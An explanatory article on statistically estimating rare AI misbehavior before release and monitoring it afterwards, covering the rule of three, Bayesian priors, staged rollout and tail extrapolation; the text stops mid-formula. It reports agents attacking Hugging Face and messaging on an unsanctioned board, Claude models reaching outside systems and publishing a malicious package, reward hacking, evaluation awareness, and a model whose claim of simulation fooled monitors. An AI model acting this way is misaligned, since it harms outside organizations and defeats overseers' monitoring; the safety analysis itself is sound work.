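# Estimating the rate of rare AI misbehavior before release, and monitoring for it afterwards

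## Rare misbehavior and the two ways to deal with it

Rare misbehavior in an AI system is unwanted behavior that occurs in such a small share of its work that ordinary testing seldom reveals it. A chatbot may give working instructions for a poison to one user in many millions. An agent, which is a language model with tools such as a command line or an email account, may delete files that nobody asked it to delete. Developers test new models before release, but on far fewer queries than the models later receive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions of queries a day. A failure that never appears in testing can therefore happen regularly after release.

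### One failure in 10 million tasks

Take an imaginary service whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, and suppose that one task in 10 million contains a serious misbehavior. The misbehavior rate, p, is the probability that a random task from the service's usage distribution contains the behavior. The usage distribution is the mix of inputs, tools and settings that the agents meet in real use. The exposure, N, is the number of tasks they carry out over a stated period. The expected number of events is the rate times the exposure:

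p × N = 1/10,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 1 event a day.

The chance of at least one event in N independent tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^N, because each task passes without incident with probability 1 − p and all N do so with probability (1 − p)^N. For one day of the service, the chance is 63%. No events occur on 37% of days, exactly one occurs on another 37%, and two or more occur on the rest. Over a week, the chance of at least one event is 99.9%.

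Now suppose the company tests the agent on 100,000 tasks before release, far more than usual. The expected number of events is 0.01, and the chance of seeing any is about 1%. The company will almost certainly get a clean result, release the agent, and then have about 365 incidents in the first year. The clean result is nearly worthless as evidence that the agent never misbehaves, since an agent that never does would pass every time and this one passes 99 times in 100. Testing a million tasks raises the chance of seeing an event only to 9.5%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) likewise warns that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a run of a million. A test with no failures does support an upper confidence bound, the highest rate still plausible at a stated confidence such as 95%, but lowering that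 bound to one in 10 million takes tens of millions of tasks.

The formula for "at least one" assumes that tasks fail independently, which may not be true of agents that share a model and can communicate. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the research institute METR found that about 700 agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face over six days in July 2026, and that about 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board. If failures in the imaginary service came in bursts of 700 at the same average rate, the company would typically see no incidents for close to two years and then 700 at once. The average of one a day would still be correct, but it would be a poor guide to any particular day, and a short test would be even less likely to catch a failure.

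The rate is also an average over very different inputs. Jones and colleagues work with the elicitation probability, the probability that one fixed prompt produces the behavior when the model answers it repeatedly. Their chance of at least one event gives each prompt its own value:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A rate of one in 10 million can mean that every task carries the same tiny risk, or that the agent fails a tenth of the time on one task in a million. The difference matters most when people deliberately search for prompts that cause failures. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals) that seems ineffective after thousands of attempts in an evaluation but works after a million in real use. A misbehavior rate is therefore hard to interpret without a stated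 usage distribution.

### Estimating before release, and catching failures in use

One approach is to estimate or bound the misbehavior rate before release, and to hold back or repair the model if the rate is too high. The simplest method is to run many tasks and count. Deployment simulation makes the tasks more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recorded conversations with an older model and had an unreleased model write the next reply. OpenAI reports that the method's lower limit in its experiments was about one in 200,000 messages. That is 50 times the rate in the running example, so a failure at that limit would occur 50 times a day in the imaginary service. Jones and colleagues try to estimate rates too low to measure by sampling, extrapolating from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

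An estimate has the great advantage that developers can get it before anyone is harmed, but it is only as good as the match between the tests and real use. Tests can leave out situations that users will create, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

The other approach is to watch live use, detect failures and respond. An after-the-fact monitor reviews an action once the agent has taken it, while a blocking monitor must approve an action before it takes effect. Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If the imaginary company reviewed a tenth of its transcripts, it would have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing any given event. Anthropic has since added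 a classifier for its test environments that stops a suspicious action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

Blocking stops a single act. Rollback returns the whole system to an earlier state, and repair changes the model or its safeguards to keep the failure from recurring. Anthropic used rollback and repair during training in February 2026. It discarded three days of a training run after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task, and then changed the training environments before resuming. In live use, the amount of harm depends on the detection delay, which lasts from the misbehavior until someone able to act recognizes it, and the response time, which lasts from then until the harmful activity ends. For each day these two take together, the imaginary company has one more event on average.

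Monitoring doesn't require an estimate of the failure rate, but an after-the-fact monitor can detect a failure only once it has happened, so the first failure still harms someone.

### Staged rollout

Staged rollout falls between the two approaches. The developer first releases the system to a small share of users or tasks and expands only if what it observes is acceptable. Suppose the imaginary company starts with 1% of its traffic, or 100,000 tasks a day. If the true rate turned out to be one in 10,000, a thousand times higher than supposed, the first day would bring about 10 events instead of the 1,000 that a full release would bring, and the company could stop there. The small stage helps much less with a failure that occurs once in 10 million tasks. A week at 1% has about a 7% chance of producing one, and the company would have to stay at that level for 100 days to expect a single event.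 Staged rollout therefore limits the damage from failures that are more common than expected, but truly rare failures will mostly go unseen in the early stages.

A small live stage adds the real surroundings that a test lacks. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulation that the bank Nubank uses to screen AI customer-service agents before they reach customers. It runs 100 trajectories in under ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls and a faulty serving configuration. But tools that would change anything return synthetic responses, so the simulation doesn't test side effects, persistent state or the behavior of the bank's backend systems. Nubank therefore pairs it with live evaluation and bases deployment decisions on observed customer outcomes.

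OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a full cycle of this kind for a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model did things that the existing evaluations had not captured, including working around restrictions on its environment. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations, found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and restored limited access. This is OpenAI's account of its own process, and it doesn't give the number of tasks needed to calculate a rate.

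### Exposure begins before release

The OpenAI model had not been publicly released when it caused trouble. Agents also use tools during training, internal evaluation and staff use, and some of those tools reach real systems. In an assessment of four incidents, Anthropic reports that its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. OpenAI's agents were also being evaluated when they attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

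The rate of misbehavior in these evaluations is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Evaluators request attacks and run the models with safeguards switched off, and Anthropic notes that the evaluations reward persistence in working around obstacles and are run many thousands of times. But any count of exposure should include them, because a developer that starts monitoring on release day misses a period in which its least tested models do some of their riskiest work.

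If the imaginary company gave the agent real tools and ran 30 million tasks before release to find its rare failure, it should expect to cause three real failures during the test. Simulated tools avoid this but make the test less realistic. OpenAI calls replaying agent tasks with real tool access "potentially dangerous" and uses another language model to imitate the tools' responses.

### False alarms and missed events

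Nobody can read 10 million transcripts a day, so both approaches rely on an automated judge, often another language model. The judge is usually called a grader before release and a monitor in live use. Its recall is the share of real misbehaviors it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless interactions it flags.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 10,000 false alarms a day in the imaginary service, for one real event. If the monitor catches every real event, an alarm still has only about one chance in 10,000 of being real, because the base rate, the share of tasks that are harmful, is so low. Checking a day's alarms at three minutes each would take 500 hours, or more than 60 people on eight-hour shifts. The company could set the monitor to flag fewer tasks, but that usually lowers recall, and at 80% recall the monitor misses one real event in five.

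Anthropic's search for further incidents is an example. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents already known and no others of similar or worse severity, or one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Most of the flags were not strictly errors, since internet access is often harmless. The transcripts came from tests, training and other internal work, so these figures don't give a misbehavior rate for public use. They do show why a simple first filter needs a more careful second stage.

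Recall is harder to measure, because a missed event leaves no flag to count. Anthropic's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because the search that collected the transcripts left some out. When the company tested new after-the-fact monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, the monitors missed the one it considered most worrying. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true.

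Human reviewers can also dismiss a correct flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed flags on some flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A reviewer who has seen thousands of false alarms has good reason to expect another, and a better monitor does not help if the reviewer dismisses its one correct flag too.

Graders in a pre-release test face the same arithmetic. If r is recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of replies that the grader flags is

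flagged share = r × p + f × (1 − p).

With recall r at 90%, a false positive rate f of 0.1% and a misbehavior rate p of one in 10 million, the flagged share differs from that of a perfectly behaved model by less than one part in 10,000. Telling the two models apart requires a human check of the flagged replies or a far more accurate grader. Low recall, by contrast, makes the grader miss real failures, so a clean test of 100,000 tasks with a grader that catches half of all failures gives only as much evidence as a clean test of 50,000 with a perfect one.

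Williams and colleagues split the problem of coverage into a sample-size problem and an auditing problem, and caution that their reported rates come from graders that may be imperfect. They run the same graders before and after release, which makes the test of the forecast fair, but both rates will omit any kind of misbehavior that the graders cannot detect.

### Rarity, severity and reversibility

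How often a failure happens, how much harm it does, and whether anyone can undo it are separate questions. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Failure | Example | What follows for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Common, mild, reversible | The agent puts a date in the wrong format | Ordinary tests find it, and users can correct it |
| Common, mild, irreversible | The agent emails a customer under the wrong name | Nobody can unsend the email, but the harm is small |
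| Common, severe | The agent pays one invoice in 100 to the wrong account | A modest test should find it before release |
| Rare, mild, reversible | The agent files a document in the wrong folder | A search for it may cost more than the failure |
| Rare, severe, reversible | The agent deletes a database that has a full backup | Fast detection and restoration keep the harm down |
| Rare, severe, irreversible | The agent publishes patients' medical records | Tests will probably miss it, and detection afterwards comes too late |

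Data on reversibility are scarce. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents on the company's public interface for developers, and 0.8% of these actions appeared irreversible. If every task in the imaginary service involved a single action and the same share were irreversible, the service would take 80,000 irreversible actions a day. If misbehavior occurred at random among actions, one event in 125 would be irreversible, or about three a year.

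There are reasons to distrust that last figure. Claude based its classifications on individual tool calls, often without seeing the system around them, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which is usually harmless. More importantly, misbehavior may not be spread randomly across tool calls. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An agent that is working around its restrictions may well choose the tools whose effects spread beyond its developer's control.

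Reversibility also depends as much on the system the agent works in as on the agent. The deleted database can be restored only if there is a backup, and a monitor has time to stop an email if it is held in a queue for ten minutes before it is sent.

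## What failure-free testing can prove

A test with no failures rules out high misbehavior rates but not low ones. If the imaginary company runs 100,000 test tasks without seeing a failure, a short calculation gives the highest misbehavior rate that is still plausible.

### The rule of three

Assume that the test tasks are independent draws from the usage distribution and that each one contains the misbehavior with probability p. All n tasks are then clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

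(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n test tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 100,000 clean tasks the bound is 3 in 100,000, or up to 300 events a day at 10 million tasks a day. The agent in the running example causes one event a day, and the test can't distinguish it from an agent that causes 200. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million takes 30 million clean tasks. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the company needs 46 million clean tasks.

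The 95% means that an agent with a rate above the bound would have failed at least once in at least 95% of such tests. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that these two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people make decisions with either.

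Public safety tests for language models are much smaller than the imaginary company's. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Cutting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight suites in the comparison has 2,100. A perfect score on that suite bounds the failure rate at one in 701. Seven of the eight have enough prompts to test for a failure rate of one in 100. Researchers also built sets such as AdvBench to resemble malicious requests, not everyday use, so multiplying the bound by a service's daily traffic does not give a valid forecast of incidents.

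The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to tests that produce failures. For k failures in n tasks, its one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would happen only 5% of the time. One failure in 100,000 tasks gives a bound of 4.7 in 100,000, or about 470 events a day at 10 million tasks a day. Ten failures give a bound of 17 in 100,000, less than twice the observed rate. Common failures are therefore fairly easy to measure, but an estimate based on only a few failures is very imprecise.

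### Why testing runs out

The rule of three puts the upper bound on the expected number of events over N tasks at 3N/n after n clean tests. Bringing that bound down to one event therefore takes 3N clean tests. The imaginary service carries out 3.65 billion tasks a year, so the company would need about 11 billion clean tests to achieve this for its first year.

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software. A common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

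Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a very low failure rate. They wrote the chance of failure during a flight as 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), where p is the chance of failure on each input, K is the number of inputs per unit of time and t is the length of the flight. If a computer handles ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure during that flight to one in a billion, p must be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Such a computer would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 of them running side by side, the first failure would take an average of about 114 years.

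Fixing faults found during testing helps less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli took data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a trend and extended it to estimate that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each repair leaves behind faults that are harder to find. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, in which case the earlier failure-free record no longer applies to the program.

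Copies of a model are cheap to run, which gives AI developers an advantage over the aircraft engineers. Butler and Finelli assumed that a tester could rarely afford more than ten computers. The imaginary company can already run 10 million tasks a day, so 30 million tests would be expensive but possible, taking up its full capacity for three days. A bound of one in a billion would require 3 billion tasks without a failure, or 300 days at full capacity, and by then the company would probably want to replace the model. Someone must also decide whether each output was acceptable, which Butler and Finelli noted can take longer than producing it.

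Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by asking about future operation instead of the failure rate. Suppose that software has run for a time t₀ without failing, and that the observer starts with a prior (a probability distribution describing beliefs before the test) that favors no failure rate over any other. The chance of a further period t without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

An observer who has seen 1,000 clean hours should therefore give even odds on another 1,000, and would need to see a billion clean hours before giving even odds on another billion. The same reasoning applies to tasks. After 100,000 clean tests, the imaginary company has only about a 1% chance of getting through its first full day without an event.

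### What prior evidence would have to supply

The alternative is to start with well-founded confidence. In Bayesian inference, an observer multiplies the prior by the probability of the test results under each possible failure rate, and rescales the product to get an updated distribution. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior with two numbers, a and b. Roughly speaking, a acts like a number of failures already seen, and b like hours of operation already observed. After t₀ clean hours, the chance of t more is

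((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

In the worked example, the software must have at least a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the developer can test it for only 1,000 hours. A prior with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 exactly meets the requirement if the test produces no failures. Before any testing (t₀ = 0), the same prior already gives a 45.8% chance of a million hours without failure. The test raises that chance by only about four percentage points, so an observer who believes in the software afterwards essentially believed in it at the start.

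Choosing a neutral prior doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice when no events have occurred. After 100,000 clean tasks, a prior that spreads belief evenly over all rates leads the imaginary company to expect about 100 events a day. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 50 from the same data.

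A good record with similar products could justify a stronger prior. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five earlier models without the failure would give 6/7, or 86%. This assumes that the new model is the same kind of product as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are. A new language model may differ from its predecessor in its training data, training method and tools, so 86% is probably too high. Littlewood and Strigini also considered mathematical proof as a basis for a stronger prior, but proof needs a formal description of correct behavior, which nobody has for the open-ended work of a language-model agent.

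Littlewood and Strigini saw more promise in designing the wider system so that no single program has to be so reliable. Under British nuclear power guidelines at the time, no one could assume a failure probability better than one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability. In the imaginary service, a blocking monitor that catches 999 failures in 1,000 would turn an agent failure rate of one in 10,000 into one harmful event in 10 million tasks. This calculation holds only if the monitor maintains that catch rate on the tasks where the agent actually fails. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for any program. The same could easily happen with an agent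 and its monitor, especially if both come from the same family of models.

### Expanding exposure in steps

Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". It then finds the most pessimistic conclusion across all priors that fit the statement. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive such worst cases for the probability that software will run without failure in future.

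A small doubt can dominate the estimated probability of failure. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a system that an assessor is 90% sure fails once in 10 million missions, and assigns the remaining 10% to a rate of one in 100. The overall probability of failure is then about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the doubt. Failure-free operation reduces that doubt. If the imaginary company starts from the same 90% belief and completes 100,000 tasks without failure, a rate of one in 100 is ruled out. The remaining rate that would raise the estimate most is about one in 100,000, because an agent with that rate would still pass the test about a third of the time. The worst-case expectation falls to five events a day. The even prior gave 100, so the lower figure depends mostly on the 90% belief.

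Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this reasoning into a rule for releasing a system gradually. Instead of trying to prove that it is safe for its whole life, they ask how much longer it can run with, say, a 95% chance of no accident. Let P be the prior probability that the system has no relevant fault at all, and suppose that otherwise it fails at some unknown rate q. After T clean tasks, the chance that the next kT tasks are also clean is

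(P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T).

The method uses the q that makes this chance smallest. This worst value lies in the middle, because a very high q would already have caused failures and a very low one would add little risk in the period ahead. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the chance of no accident is 94% even in the worst case. Bishop and colleagues tabulate the prior needed for 95% confidence. The last column applies their figures to the imaginary company after its test of 100,000 tasks without a failure.

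| Further operation, as a multiple of clean operation so far | Prior probability of no fault needed | Further tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% | 4,000 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 20,000 |
| 1 | 82% | 100,000 |
| 5 | 92% | 500,000 |
| 100 | 95% | 10 million |

A company with little prior confidence can still proceed, but only in small steps. In the bottom row, which covers one full day of the service, the prior confidence needed is the same, after rounding, as the confidence sought, so the 100,000 tests add almost no confidence.

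With a prior of 92%, the company could run 500,000 more tasks, then 3 million, then 18 million, as long as each step produced no failures. If the agent failed once in 10 million tasks, it would get through the first two steps about 70% of the time. The third step would then have an 83% chance of producing at least one failure. The schedule keeps the amount of new exposure in proportion to the evidence, which the company can defend with figures, but it doesn't prevent the first failure.

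The allowance is a number of tasks, so it runs out sooner when usage grows. Bishop and colleagues calculate this effect for fleets of self-driving vehicles. With k = 5 and a constant number of vehicles, one failure-free year supports five more. If vehicles join the fleet at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the same evidence supports only about 1.45 more years (√6 − 1). An AI service can grow much faster than a vehicle fleet. Ten failure-free days at 1% of the imaginary company's traffic would cover a million tasks and support 5 million more. Those would last 50 days at the same traffic level, or 12 hours at full traffic.

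A language-model agent probably does not qualify for this version of the argument. Its authors think that simple safety subsystems in controlled settings could plausibly have a substantial chance of zero faults, but that this is not generally true of complex control software that depends on machine learning. They also note that extensive checking did not keep serious faults out of the early Space Shuttle software, which had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. And a single accident removes all the confidence the method has built up, because it proves that the system has a fault.

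For a complex system, Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing the starting belief that the failure rate is probably zero with a weaker one, that it is probably below some small value. If the company chooses one in 10 million, the next 100,000 tasks carry at most a 1% risk under that belief, and the method works much as before. But because the method treats the agent as though its rate were exactly one in 10 million, it would never give more than a 0.1% chance of a full week without failures, however long the clean record. To go further, the company needs other evidence that the rate is lower still. The formal case for staged rollout therefore holds for the early steps but stops holding at roughly the scale where very rare failures begin to appear.

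### The assumptions behind the numbers

All of these calculations assume that failures are judged reliably, the system doesn't change, trials are independent, and test inputs come from the same distribution as real use. Each of these assumptions is hard to satisfy with language models.

A zero means only that the grader reported no failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper from medicine, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the imaginary company's 300 events a day become 600. This correction assumes that the grader misses failures at random. If it always misses one kind, such as lies too subtle for it to detect, the test gives no bound on how often that kind occurs.

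A grader may also have no category for a failure that nobody foresaw. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the combined probability of all failure types that have not yet appeared, and the bound stays valid however often the testers look at their results. A standard estimate of the chance that the next task produces a new type uses the number of types seen exactly once. If 12 types had each appeared once in 100,000 tasks, the estimate would be about 12 in 100,000. The paper checks its bound in 1,000 simulated evaluations, each drawing 3,000 sessions from a recorded set of 4,961, so the bound can be compared with the true figure. But a real evaluator would still have to recognize a new type when it appeared.

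Developers often retrain a model, rewrite its instructions, connect new tools or adjust its safeguards, and strictly speaking each change resets the count of clean tasks to zero. Old evidence keeps some value if there is good reason to think the change did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for autonomous vehicles, with 80% prior confidence in the system and 90% confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, adding 1,000 from the old ones raises confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. More old evidence beyond that hardly helps, because it can't show whether the change was safe.

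Tests that repeat the same prompt may not be independent. Suppose that the company gets its 100,000 tests by running 1,000 prompts 100 times each. If failures were purely random, these tests would count as 100,000 trials. If failures depended entirely on the prompt, the tests would count as only 1,000 trials, and the bound would be 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 events a day. Real models fall somewhere between. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that every model it tested sometimes failed when given the same prompt repeatedly, even with settings that limit randomness. Repeating prompts is therefore worthwhile, but it can't replace testing a wide range of them.

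Test results are far from independent when all copies of an agent share a trigger. Thousands of copies may read the same altered web page or install the same malicious software package on the same day. Imagine a trigger that appears on one day in 1,000 and makes 1% of that day's tasks fail. The average failure rate is one in 100,000, but a test on an ordinary day would come out clean however many tasks it contained, and the imaginary service would have 100,000 failures on the day of the trigger. The relevant trials are days, so by the rule of three we would need 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years of testing. A very long clean run may also mean that the tests repeat one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, once an assessor allows for correlated tests, further clean results can eventually lower the conservative confidence that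 the system meets a required failure rate, unless the system has some chance of being free of faults.

Test inputs must also resemble real use. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter, and a developer can't sample requests that users will invent only after testing ends. Reweighting or adding test cases can correct for known differences. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is a harder problem. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it believes it is being tested, recognizes 99% of test tasks as tests, and never mistakes real use for a test. Then only about 1,000 of the 100,000 clean tasks are informative, and the bound is again 30,000 events a day. If the model recognizes every test, no number of clean results provides evidence about its behavior in use.

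A test can also overstate the rate of misbehavior in ordinary use, because a model that expects no real consequences may do things it would otherwise avoid. But it may do the same things in ordinary use if it wrongly thinks it is in a simulation, like the Claude model that described real systems as simulated.

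## Laboratory methods for rates too small to sample

A pass-or-fail test usually records one reply to each prompt, so a prompt that produces a harmful reply one time in 1,000 looks the same as a prompt that never does. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

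Most developers cannot afford to sample 10,000 replies to every prompt, and doing so would still reveal little about rates below one in 10,000. Searching for prompts that make a model misbehave is cheaper, but a successful search shows only that a failure exists, and the prompt it finds may be one that no user would write. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate very low rates from a modest number of samples. Some methods extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test to the riskier ones that a larger population will contain. Others deliberately make the rare replies common, then correct the estimate for that change.

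### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues observe that much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts measures Q(100) directly and Q(1,000) roughly, but assessing a service that handles 10 million tasks a day requires Q(10,000,000).

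The extrapolation relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of only three types of distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

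A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, and one in 1,000 has a score of −1.9. Scores can take any value, so a line drawn through them never leads to a probability above 1. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, a Gumbel tail means that for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. Setting the share to 1/n and converting back to probabilities gives

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(1/a),

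with C = e^(b/a). Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor, which is below 1. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the imaginary company measures elicitation probabilities for 1,000 prompts and finds that Q(100) is 0.0006% and Q(1,000) is 0.012%. The values of −ln Q are 12 and 9, so each tenfold increase multiplies −ln Q by 0.75.

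| One prompt in | −ln Q | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.012% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% | Extrapolated |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.63% | Extrapolated |
| 1 million | 3.80 | 2.2% | Extrapolated |
| 10 million | 2.85 | 5.8% | Extrapolated |

The misbehavior rate is the average elicitation probability over all prompts. If the same curve held for every prompt, the rate would be about one in 1.1 million, or nine events a day in the imaginary service. A test that ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. But about two-thirds of the risk would come from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, so most of the forecast depends on the extrapolated part of the curve.

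The forecast is also sensitive to the few worst prompts in the sample. If Q(1,000) had come out at 0.007%, the forecast for the worst prompt in 10 million would be 2%, and if it had come out at 0.022%, the forecast would be 13%. A different set of 1,000 prompts could easily shift the measured value that much.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured each query's elicitation probability, here the chance that a model would answer with one exact harmful sentence, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each. A model computes the probability of a given sentence in a single pass, so the researchers could measure very low probabilities without sampling any replies. Using between 100 and 1,000 queries, they forecast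 the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The Gumbel method's forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average, and 72% of them came within a factor of ten. The researchers compared it with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and missed by a factor of about 250. The curve's shape depends mainly on ordinary queries, which may be a poor guide to the extreme ones. The log-normal method underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can make an unsafe release look safe.

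An average error of a factor of 50 is large for a release decision, but the exact sentences were often extraordinarily unlikely, and the researchers' chart of the results runs down to probabilities of 10⁻⁴⁰. The errors were smaller for other quantities. When the researchers forecast how many queries would make a telltale keyword likely, the Gumbel method was off by a factor of six or seven and the log-normal by a factor of 2,000 or more. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000, the Gumbel method was off by a factor of about 20 and the log-normal by about 300.

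Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment. They sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5, and three times in four they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%. These forecasts were much easier to make, though, since 100 replies are too few to measure elicitation probabilities much below 1%.

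Another experiment used 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields as prompts, and tested whether the model chose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by about five percentage points on average. A developer would most need a forecast when no instructions in the test set had made the model choose such an answer. In those cases, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method.

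Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most about three orders of magnitude. And yet going from 1,000 prompts to one day of the imaginary service's traffic requires four orders of magnitude, and going to a full year requires more than six. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but their forecasts for automated attacks tended to be too high, increasingly so the further they extrapolated. The method gives no confidence interval, so a user can't tell how uncertain a long extrapolation is.

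They suggest that developers could keep updating the curve during live use. The highest elicitation probability so far would then show how close the system is to a failure, and the forecast would show how much longer it could run at low risk. Real traffic would also replace artificial prompts.

### Making rare replies common

Jones and colleagues relied on exact sentences because sampling full replies is so expensive. Importance sampling is a standard way to lower that cost. The researcher draws replies from an altered model, called the proposal, that misbehaves much more often than the original, and gives each reply a weight that undoes the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability of reply x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The estimate from k replies is

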